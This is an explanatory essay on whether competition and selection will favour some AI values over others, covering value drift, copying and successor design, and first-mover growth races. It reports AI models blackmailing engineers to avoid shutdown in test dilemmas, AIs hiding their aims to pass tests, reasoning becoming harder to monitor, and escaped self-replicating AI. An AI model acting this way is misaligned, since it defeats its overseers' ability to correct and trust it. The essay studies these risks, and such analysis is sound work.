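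Preventing value drift also takes repeated effort, but this doesn't generally give bad values an advantage over good ones. Someone who wants the universe full of paper clips has as much reason to check that the next generation still wants paper clips as a Eudaimonian has to check that it is still kind. A locust can skip the checking only if it wants growth by anything, rather than growth by its own kind.

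### Persuading others and stopping to think

It may be easier to win support for some values than for others. It is easier to rally people around simple goals and to build institutions for goals that anyone can check. This mostly affects the resources each value system has at the start, because persuasion matters only while undecided people or AIs have resources to give. The effect can also favour good values. Few people would knowingly give their savings to an AI that wanted to turn the world into paper clips, so such an AI would have to hide its aim, while an AI that wanted to cure diseases could state its aim openly.

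During fast growth, a side that stops to reflect before acting falls far behind. If everyone's resources double every year, a side that pauses for one year and then grows as fast as its rival ends up with a third of the total. If they double every month, it ends up with about 0.025 per cent. Although the pause happens only once, it sets a side back more than many recurring burdens do. Later, when travel time limits growth, a one-year delay matters only in an extremely close race.

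Most reflection can be postponed, or done by a small group while everyone else keeps growing, but reflection about irreversible steps cannot wait. Commenters on the talk worried about a rush to launch space probes, because people who wanted to think first, or to put safeguards in place everywhere, would lose ground to those who simply launched.

Carlsmith adds that an agent might gain from not thinking even when it is making a mistake by its own standards. Its strategy might cause suffering that it never considers but would object to if it did. Unlike the locust, such an agent could in principle recognize its mistake, but it might already have won by then.

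### Does wanting power for its own sake help?

Carlsmith also suggests that competition gradually pulls everyone towards locust values. Most people want money for what it can buy. Someone who comes to love money for itself may work longer and spend less, and so end up richer. If the attitude passes to their heirs or copies, it spreads, and the original reason for wanting money disappears.

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) makes the strongest version of this claim. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will "simply value more descendants". He thinks a simple, abstract goal would work better in changing environments than humans' large mess of poorly understood habits and desires, because it would help its holder work out what to do when old habits no longer fit. He later added that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some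 of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though this could be hard to sustain for long.

Hanson's argument shows why a clear goal might beat a mess of habits, but not why growth must be the final goal. A Eudaimonian that knows it has to grow first can also work out what to do in a new environment. The same is true of AI training in Mallen's model, because selection acts on what an AI does. An AI that wants influence for itself and one that wants influence to make paper clips can be equally successful if they behave the same way.

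Wanting growth directly might still save an AI some thought. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking, which is similar to wanting growth directly, as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means. The saving is probably tiny for a capable planner. If an agent spent one second a day reminding itself why it was growing, and this slowed its growth in proportion, it would end up with 49.97 per cent of the total against a rival that never needed reminding. The saving could matter more in training, where a small gain in speed or simplicity may affect which goals an AI develops. But Mallen notes that there are vastly more long-term goals that lead an AI to seek influence as a means than ways of wanting influence for itself.

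An AI might also lose its final goal if training never gives it a chance to act on that goal. The parts of the network that represent the goal may weaken until only the pursuit of reward is left. A Eudaimonian probe would be an extreme case, since it might race for billions of years without making anyone happy. The danger is greatest if the probe keeps learning and its goal is stored together with its skills, because a separate written record of the goal wouldn't fade from lack of use.

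Wanting growth for its own sake is most advantageous when growth conflicts with the final goal. Mallen's examples include an AI that accepts a deal with its developers because the deal serves its goal, even though the AI will have less influence afterwards. In the contest for a second galaxy, the patient player holds back part of what it owns when burning it would win too little. An agent that wanted only growth would refuse the deal and hold nothing back in the contest.

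Wanting power for its own sake can also be a disadvantage, because people and AIs tend to become attached to a particular kind of power. An agent that loved weapons would build more than it needed and have fewer resources left for factories. Mallen describes a test in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward takes the offer, and the developers then try to train the tendency out of it. An AI that wants lasting influence would refuse, and one that wants paper clips might too.

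An agent that already pursues growth perfectly as a means therefore gains almost nothing by wanting it for itself, until its own goal requires it to stop growing. Less perfect agents may gain more, because wanting growth for itself would keep them working even when they lost sight of why they needed it. The pull that Carlsmith describes is thus strongest on poor planners and near the end of the race. Before then, a locust and a Eudaimonian could behave alike for a very long time and then do completely different things. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about training, where nearly identical behaviour can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motive. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which could lead an AI to change its goals without any selection.

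Knowing what is right would not necessarily protect an agent's values from selection. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith considers the possibility that moral truths exist and that any superintelligence would discover them and feel some motivation to follow them. If a weaker motivation gave even a small advantage, enough selection would produce minds that knew what was good and did something else. He compares this to a hypothetical branch of mathematics in which being wrong made people more powerful. Selection for intelligence would usually favour correct mathematics, but strong enough selection for power could produce minds with a blind spot in that branch.

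### Advantages for good values

A questioner at the talk objected that asymmetries need not favour bad values. Bad agents may also dislike destroying resources, for instance, and it is hard to say in general whom a given asymmetry would hurt. Carlsmith largely agreed, admitting that his argument lets him choose whichever rival has an advantage over good values, and that a bad value system could have its own strict rules or fragile creatures to protect. It would be surprising if no possible value system had any advantage over ours, but he took some comfort in the possibility that the rivals he worries about won't be among those that actually appear. He still thought that the pursuit of good might have to be very ruthless to compete, whoever the rivals were.

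He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, good values could do badly in a war but well in a long period of trade, where an agent that keeps its word can make agreements that nobody would offer to one that has repeatedly broken truces.

Another questioner suggested that markets would reward good AI systems, because people will buy the ones that serve them well. Carlsmith replied that markets weight people's preferences by their wealth. Customers can therefore give good values an advantage only while they have enough money to influence the market, and they might also buy an AI that only seems good.

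The table below compares AIs with five types of values, assuming that all the AIs are equally capable and plan well. "Total welfare" means adding up all the good and bad in everyone's lives, now or later, with no absolute rules. "Strict moral rules" means a long-term goal plus rules against lying, seizing and causing suffering.

| Source of the cost | Total welfare | Paper clips | Near-term human comfort | Strict moral rules | Locust values |
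|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning resources to win | Mainly late in the race | Mainly late in the race | High, since people need them now | Mainly late in the race | None |
| Refusing to lie or seize | None, if lying and seizing raise the total | None | Only where it would hurt the people served | Recurs whenever cheating pays | None |
| Refusing to cause suffering | Only where the harm outweighs the gain | None | Only for people alive now | Recurs wherever cruelty pays | None |
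| Protecting people | Small if people are a small part of the total | None | High, and can grow with wealth | High early on, if the rules require it | None |
| Checking successors | Recurs with each redesign | Recurs with each redesign | Recurs with each redesign | Recurs with each redesign | None, if any growth will do |
| Persuading people | Moderate | High, unless it lies | Low | Moderate | High, unless it lies |
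| Stopping to reflect | Mostly can wait | Little needed | Little needed | Cannot wait if a rule forbids acting in doubt | None |
| **Can it keep up at top speed?** | **Yes, until near the end, if checking is cheap** | **Yes, until near the end, if checking is cheap** | **No** | **Only where breaking the rules brings little gain** | **Yes** |

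## Will AI values be copied faithfully?

A value system that keeps pace with its rivals will last only if its copies and successors still hold it. Faithful copying also leaves less variation for selection. Computers can copy a finished AI almost perfectly, but building a better AI with the same values is much harder. A lineage in a long competition would probably have to do both.

### Copying a finished system

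An AI model is a long list of numbers, which a computer stores as bits, or zeros and ones. Now and then a bit flips, for example when a cosmic ray hits a memory chip. If several copies exist, a computer can compare them and, wherever they differ, use the value that most of them have. Suppose three copies of a short file are 10110, 10110 and 10010. In the third place, two copies have a 1 and one has a 0, so the computer changes the 0 to a 1.

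A vote gives the wrong answer only if the same bit has flipped in most of the copies since the last vote. As an illustration, take a model of a trillion numbers, each 16 bits long, and give every bit a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a year. If p is that chance, the probability that at least two of three copies have the same bit wrong at the end of the year is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

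The model has 16 trillion bits, so a yearly vote among three copies would let an error through about once every 21,000 years. Adding copies helps enormously:

| Copies | Chance per year that most copies have a given bit wrong | Average time between uncorrected errors in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 33 minutes |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 21,000 years |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 6 trillion years |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10²¹ years |

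A computer can also check a copy on its own by computing a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. With a 256-bit fingerprint, random damage has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed. A self-replicating probe could therefore test each new copy of its AI before switching it on, and throw away any that failed.

Living cells copy their DNA less exactly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite a rate for plant and animal cells of at most about one error per 10 billion letters, after proofreading and repair. At that rate, copying the 3 billion letters of a human genome would introduce at most about 0.3 errors on average.

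How exact the copying has to be depends on how much faster an altered copy could grow. Suppose that at every doubling a fraction u of a lineage comes out with changed values that let it grow 10 per cent faster. Copies altered early have more doublings in which to pull ahead, so after 170 doublings the ratio is, on average:

altered / unaltered ≈ u × (1 + 2^0.1 + 2^0.2 + … + 2^16.9) ≈ 1.8 million × u

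Altered copies end up as about two thirds of the total if one copy in a million changes at each doubling, and about 0.2 per cent if one in a billion does. The danger from random errors is even smaller, because a few flipped bits will usually do nothing noticeable or make the model work worse. They would very rarely give it a coherent new aim that also sped up its growth.

Majority voting assumes that the copies fail independently, so adding copies does not protect against a flaw in the voting software that damages all of them together. A vote also preserves whatever most of the copies now contain, even if that differs from the original. If an attacker alters three copies out of five, the next vote will overwrite the two good ones. If such a failure has a one-in-a-million chance each year, the model will last about a million years on average, though it would have lasted trillions if random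 errors were the only threat.

### From exact copies to lasting institutions

In *AGI and Lock-in* (dated October 2022 by the research organisation Forethought), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would make it possible to store a wide range of complex values digitally. They add that error correction could keep the record accurate, and that copies in many places could survive a large accident in any one of them. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue the stored values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

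Digital storage can preserve values more fully than a written constitution does. Later readers may interpret a constitution differently from the people who wrote it. An institution run by AI could store an entire AI system that understood the original aims and restart it whenever a dispute arose.

The argument covers only what AGI would make feasible, not whether anyone would build such an institution or hold enough power to keep it going. Even under this argument, a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt a very stable institution. Intelligent action would include a rival AI lineage's attempts to take the institution's resources, so the argument is much stronger for an institution with no serious rivals than for one in a race.

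Error correction would mostly be enough to preserve an AI's goals if the AI stored them separately from its skills, but today's systems don't. Anything they learn could therefore change their goals, and even a perfect backup preserves an AI only as it was before the new learning.

### Designing a successor

Error correction compares a copy with something it should match exactly. But a successor has to differ from its predecessor to be worth building, so its values can change even if every bit is copied correctly.

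An AI's values could change in several ways when it builds a successor. An AI that trains its own successor faces the alignment problem that human developers face now, and the training may instil slightly different values from the ones the AI intended. The two may also understand the same goal differently. For example, an AI that wants to protect people has to decide whether a computer simulation of a person counts as one, and a successor that knows more about minds may disagree while believing that it has kept the goal. Or the AI may knowingly accept a small change in values because the new design is much faster.

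Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning and adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. To pass on its values faithfully, an AI lineage would therefore have to control what its successors learn before alignment training as well as during it. Designers can also use this earlier stage to influence values, and Li and colleagues used it to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

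Small risks add up over a long line of successors. One redesign for every tenfold growth makes about 51 redesigns in all. If each has a 1 per cent chance of changing the values in an important way, there is a 60 per cent chance that the values survive them all. That chance falls to 7 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent each time, and rises to 95 per cent if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Changes too small to matter on their own are harder to catch. If each AI compares its successor only with itself, no single step may look wrong, even if the values change a lot over fifty steps. The AIs could guard against this by keeping the original AI and asking it to judge every new design. But the original might not understand a far more capable successor, and would then have to rely on explanations from the successor or from the AIs in between.

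However, fifty redesigns may be too many to assume, because technology cannot improve for ever. Once a lineage has a design it cannot usefully improve, it can go back to exact copying. If that happens after ten redesigns, a 1 per cent risk of losing the original values at each redesign leaves about a 90 per cent chance that they survive. Most of the danger to early alignment would then come in a fairly short period of rapid improvement, probably before the expansion into space had gone very far.

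### Does AI development already favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks expects values to change even if nobody makes a mistake in copying or design. He first argues that AI development meets the three conditions for selection. Many AI systems differ from one another, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. A company with a weaker design will imitate a competitor's stronger one.

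The second part is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill other males' cubs because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear. When Hendrycks calls an AI selfish, he means it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. He thinks an AI that puts a person out of work by taking over a task is often selfish in this sense.

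Animals help one another mainly when the helper benefits its relatives or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from advanced AI, because AI systems are not our relatives and will gain little from our cooperation once they are better than us at everything. If some developers build altruistic AIs anyway, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He also describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single trustworthy company supplies nearly all the world's advanced AI, leaving selection very little variation to act on.

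Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the three conditions, but they argue that the conditions are too weak to predict selfishness, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies partly inherit their temperament, and breeders let some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts the results of a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

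This objection seems right. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That is true when asking whether selection is happening at all, but the distinction matters when asking which traits selection will favour.

### Breeding and life in the wild

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations on a range from typical to marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In a typical case, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents and differ from them in small, random ways. AI development differs because engineers make large changes on purpose, with some understanding of what the changes will do. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix.

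Developers can borrow a rival's excellent engineering without adopting its bad values, but this does not help if the rival's advantage comes from the values themselves.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But a domesticated AI need not be safe, because what selection favours depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

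The outcome also depends on what developers can see. As Darwin wrote of breeders, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A developer who tests an AI selects for how it behaves in tests, and an AI that understood this could behave well while hiding its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain how it became so. This reply is weaker than it looks, because selection never explains where a new variant comes from, only why it spreads. If a training accident gave an AI a hidden aim, and that AI passed its tests slightly more easily than the others, the aim could spread without becoming any more selfish.

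They argue more convincingly that a gradual increase in selfishness would require developers to miss it, or fail to act on it, over many generations of AI. They do not rule out a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI, but they say it would not be a case of natural selection, and they concede that this would be little comfort to its victims.

Breeding by many competing breeders is harder to predict than breeding by one. Each company may choose its AI's traits carefully, yet the market can favour traits that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but they deny that ruthless competition between companies has to produce the same traits as blind selection. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. The comparison is reassuring about faults that buyers notice, such as crashes, but less so about an AI that serves its owner well at everyone else's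 expense, because the owner has no reason to stop using it.

Both sides agree that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they went "feral", meaning they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computers and money. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and runs the models on the machines it captures. Copying alone does not lead to evolution, since most computer viruses multiply without any source of variation. Highly intelligent AIs that escaped human control might also plan their own development, which could keep a lineage's values stable. But if several lineages with different values escaped, nobody would plan the competition between them, and the faster-growing ones would gain on the rest.

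### Groups of identical copies

One way to keep values stable is to restart from a saved version before they can change. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how this could work for emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do the same work. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive time of day, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Most people would object to being deleted, but he uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that accept it because it serves a shared aim.

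The same routine limits value drift. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved version, which its makers can test exhaustively, and agrees to be deleted before experience has much time to change it. Suppose each day of experience has a 1 per cent chance of changing a copy's values. After a year of running continuously, about 97 per cent of the copies would have changed. If each copy started afresh from the saved version every morning, no more than about 1 per cent would have changed at any time.

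The drawback is that the copies lose what they have learned. To keep a new skill, the group has to save a new version that includes it and test that version's motives again. Language models already work in a similar way. A model normally starts each conversation from the same stored numbers, which the conversation does not change. Every few months, its makers replace the stored version with a newly trained one, whose values can differ.

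Shulman expects competition to favour these groups strongly. In an open market for emulated labour, people would keep making copies until wages barely covered the rent on the hardware. A lineage that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the others, and emulations that insisted on staying alive could not afford the rent. A group that does not mind losing members would also have an advantage in war. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but kill nine tenths of the attacker's own population, individuals who care about their own survival would probably not want to attack. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because it could soon replace the dead with new copies.

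Any value system that gives weight to each copy's survival is therefore at a disadvantage, and its holders cannot put that concern off until later. But many other values are compatible with accepting deletion. A patriot might accept it for the same reason a soldier accepts the risk of death. Others may not regard deletion as death. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teleporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Selection for superorganisms would favour willingness to be deleted, but would do little to determine which aim the copies share. The first successful groups could then preserve their aims extremely well.

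For this reason, Shulman suggests that people try to make early emulations benevolent through careful selection and testing. But he warns that a lineage near subsistence could be ruined by falling slightly behind, so it would be under great pressure to try risky changes to its software, including some that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. Even groups that are able to copy their values exactly might therefore decide to risk altering them to stay competitive.

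### How well do trained values carry over today?

Current AI training offers some evidence about successor design, because every new model has to acquire its values through training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude.

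Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent. Another method trained the model on examples of giving advice to a user who faces an ethical problem. It did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set, although its examples did not include the kind of dilemma used in the test.

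The advice method also did best on a broader audit. Direct training on dilemmas like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Similarly, a lineage that checked its successors with a fixed set of tests could easily select for passing the tests instead of for the values they were meant to measure.

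Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is encouraging, because further training might make values drift. But Anthropic controlled both stages and wanted the values to survive, so the experiment does not test what would happen if a market rewarded the opposite behaviour for many generations of models.

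Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some methods carry over much better than others, but it suggests that developers cannot yet rely on the good methods to work across the full range of situations a model will meet.

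AI systems have also begun to do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. An AI may therefore be able to correct known faults in a successor somewhat larger than the models it can experiment on. However, the agents could measure their success with public benchmarks, and no such benchmark exists for a subtle change in what a much more capable AI ultimately wants.

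These agents in effect bred for safety, since they kept whatever improved the safety scores. El and Zou in effect bred for persuasion, and often got somewhat less honesty. Both results fit the comparison with dogs, in which the outcome depends on what the breeder rewards. But neither experiment let the resulting models compete for resources or build successors. *Self-Replicating Language Models* is closer to a study of the long run because it follows whole lineages. The drift it describes suggests that values that do not affect growth are at risk, since selection would not repair them. They would last only if someone checked and corrected them.

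Checking may become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. His team now puts more effort into inspecting what happens inside a model. Good behaviour in current models also does not show that future models will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) told colleagues at Anthropic that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

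## What if one AI or group pulls ahead of all the others?

If one AI or group gets far ahead of everyone else within a few years, selection and value drift have little time to work, and the values that last are the winner's, whether or not they helped it win. If large economies grow faster than small ones, a small head start can be enough to get that far ahead.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

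Under exponential growth, a side that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead, because both sides grow at the same rate whatever their size. Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to size. Then:

dx/dt = a x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − a x₀ t)

Here x₀ is the starting size and the constant a sets the pace. The table shows two sides with the same values, technology and a.

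| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5/a | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.8/a | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.9/a | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.909/a | 11,000 | 11 | 1,000 to 1 |

Under the equation, the leader's size soon becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. Until it does, the follower reaches each size 0.09/a after the leader did. If the follower's first doubling takes two years, its second one year and its third six months, the lag stays at about four months. That lag matters little when an economy takes two years to double, but it is decisive when one doubles in a week.

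A lead widens much less when the acceleration is weaker. In the equation above, the growth rate doubles whenever size doubles. If it rose by only 7 per cent with each doubling, a 10 per cent lead would become a 27 per cent lead by the time the leader had grown 10,000-fold. After growing a billionfold, the leader would be about twice the size of its rival.

Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world output sped up in this way over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Rising output used to increase everything production needed, including the number of workers, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when people in richer societies began having fewer children. AI and robots that could do any human job might restore it, because an economy could then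 turn its output directly into more labour. Most economists do not expect this to speed up growth very much.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how fast such an economy might grow. A robot that cost $100,000 and replaced manual workers could earn back its price in less than six months. Fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, which suggests that machines could eventually copy themselves much faster than factories do today. There is also a lot of room to grow, since people use only about 0.01 per cent as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth.

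### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applied the same growth equation to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asked whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. This would be one route to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

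The first difficulty for a would-be leader is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead, even if the largest country is not in it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader that wants to pull ahead without trading therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose so much during the Industrial Revolution that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

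No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also hurt the leader. But if the loss of trade reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. If its output then doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks the hardest problem for his argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had already developed. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, and anyone who rents an AI can train another one on its output. The leader's companies would want to sell the robots and rent out the AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German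 workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that leaks would stop once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get near them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a good reply to the point about spying, but a weaker one to Davidson's point about trade, because the robots in Germany would still be there.

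Rivals could also join forces. If two followers pooled everything, they would start at 2.0 against the leader's 1.1, and the law that favoured the leader would then favour them. But such alliances are hard to form. Together, the second to tenth most powerful states could overpower the first today, but they do not. Some people in this debate therefore expect two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength instead of one alliance against the leader.

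Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though still surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI, owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's factories and robots doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months. If they took a year to double, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion. He later added that the company might first use AI to improve its AI software very quickly, which would make fast doubling more likely.

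Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled when one bloc's lead over another grows and when it shrinks. A lead grows because better AI is used more widely, which helps developers improve it further, and because the profits pay for more hardware. Copying and catch-up investment shrink the lead. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the simulated runs, however long the initial head start. In the rest the gap widened, though often slowly. When investment moved quickly, the gap in income reached a hundredfold within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start.

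These figures are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on an assumption about how a lead in AI directly affects further AI progress. The lead accelerated progress in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect at random from a range in which about five eighths of the values are positive, so most runs included the acceleration from the start.

Sytsma tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, a strong response prevented it in 93 per cent when a lead in AI did not help the leader get further ahead, but in only 12 per cent when it did.

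### From the Earth to the Sun and the stars

One account from space governance divides the competition into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. If nobody does that either, the competition moves on to the rest of the galaxy. The author guesses that the first stage will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the second about 30 per cent and the third almost nothing.

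An early start matters in the second stage because solar panels can power the mining of asteroids for material to make more panels. The author estimates that an array could grow about 80-fold in four years. If a company began with $500 million and a rival noticed only four years later, the rival would need $40 billion to catch up. The company might pass for an ordinary asteroid miner in the meantime, though the author is only about 20 per cent sure that this would work. Panels closer to the Sun could also shade a rival's panels farther out.

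Growth of this kind can still be exponential, and then starting late is a serious disadvantage but a small lead stays small. One critic replied that a one-year lead would be decisive, so capable rivals would never let anyone get that far ahead. Davidson could not tell whether the second stage had its own first-mover advantage or was just the same accelerating growth in a new place. He guessed that there is so much room to grow on Earth that someone would gain a decisive advantage before going into space.

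This seems right only if growth accelerates strongly. Suppose output rises in line with energy use, and the leader grows 10,000-fold, until it uses as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Under the equation above, a 10 per cent lead grows to a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Under the weaker acceleration, the lead grows to only 27 per cent, so the second stage could matter a great deal.

Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson imagines a country that has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. When its technology reaches its limits, other countries eventually catch up. But if the country claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before they do, it can keep that share after losing its technological lead. It might claim even more if whoever arrives first can take everything, but Davidson leaves this question open.

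Whoever controls the solar system's energy would start the third stage with a large advantage. Sandberg considers two groups that launch from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to every destination its rival has chosen and put more energy into each one. If the poorer group's probes travel at 0.87 times the speed of light, a richer group with eleven times the fuel per probe can reach about 0.997 times the speed of light. Over a million light-years, its probes arrive about 150,000 years earlier.

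The poorer group could put all its energy into a few fast probes aimed at the best places. But a richer group that expected this could do the same and still arrive first, though it might have to delay reaching other targets. So the poorer group's best hope is to keep its plan secret or for its rival to make a mistake.

Sandberg gives an example of such a mistake. One group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. The other group's probes would take 361 years if also sent straight there. But if the second group first spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive first, in as little as 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

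A group can therefore gain by waiting. If it can travel at speed v₁ now, or at a higher speed v₂ after a delay d, waiting gets it to a destination at distance L sooner if:

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

This rule gives the earlier figure of a billionth of the speed of light for a one-year delay over a billion light-years. Over 200 light-years, a probe travelling at 0.83 times the speed of light would have to gain over three million times as much speed to make up the same delay. Sandberg infers that well-informed rivals may wait until their technology is mature, and the richer one will then win. This gives the poorer one a reason to launch early and in secret.

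Losing a year matters much more during accelerating growth on Earth. Suppose that the leader's first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, and that a rival starts a year late. After three years the leader is twice the rival's size. After 3.9 years it is eleven times as large, and four days before the end of the fourth year it is about a hundred times as large. By then the rival has grown only fourfold. The rival would also enter the race for the stars with far less energy for its probes, and years of preparation would not make up for that if the leader prepared too.

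### How close was anyone in late 2026?

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Doubling every four months is very fast, but a small lead grows into a large one only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

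There is some evidence that progress has sped up at one developer, Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company and reviewed its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

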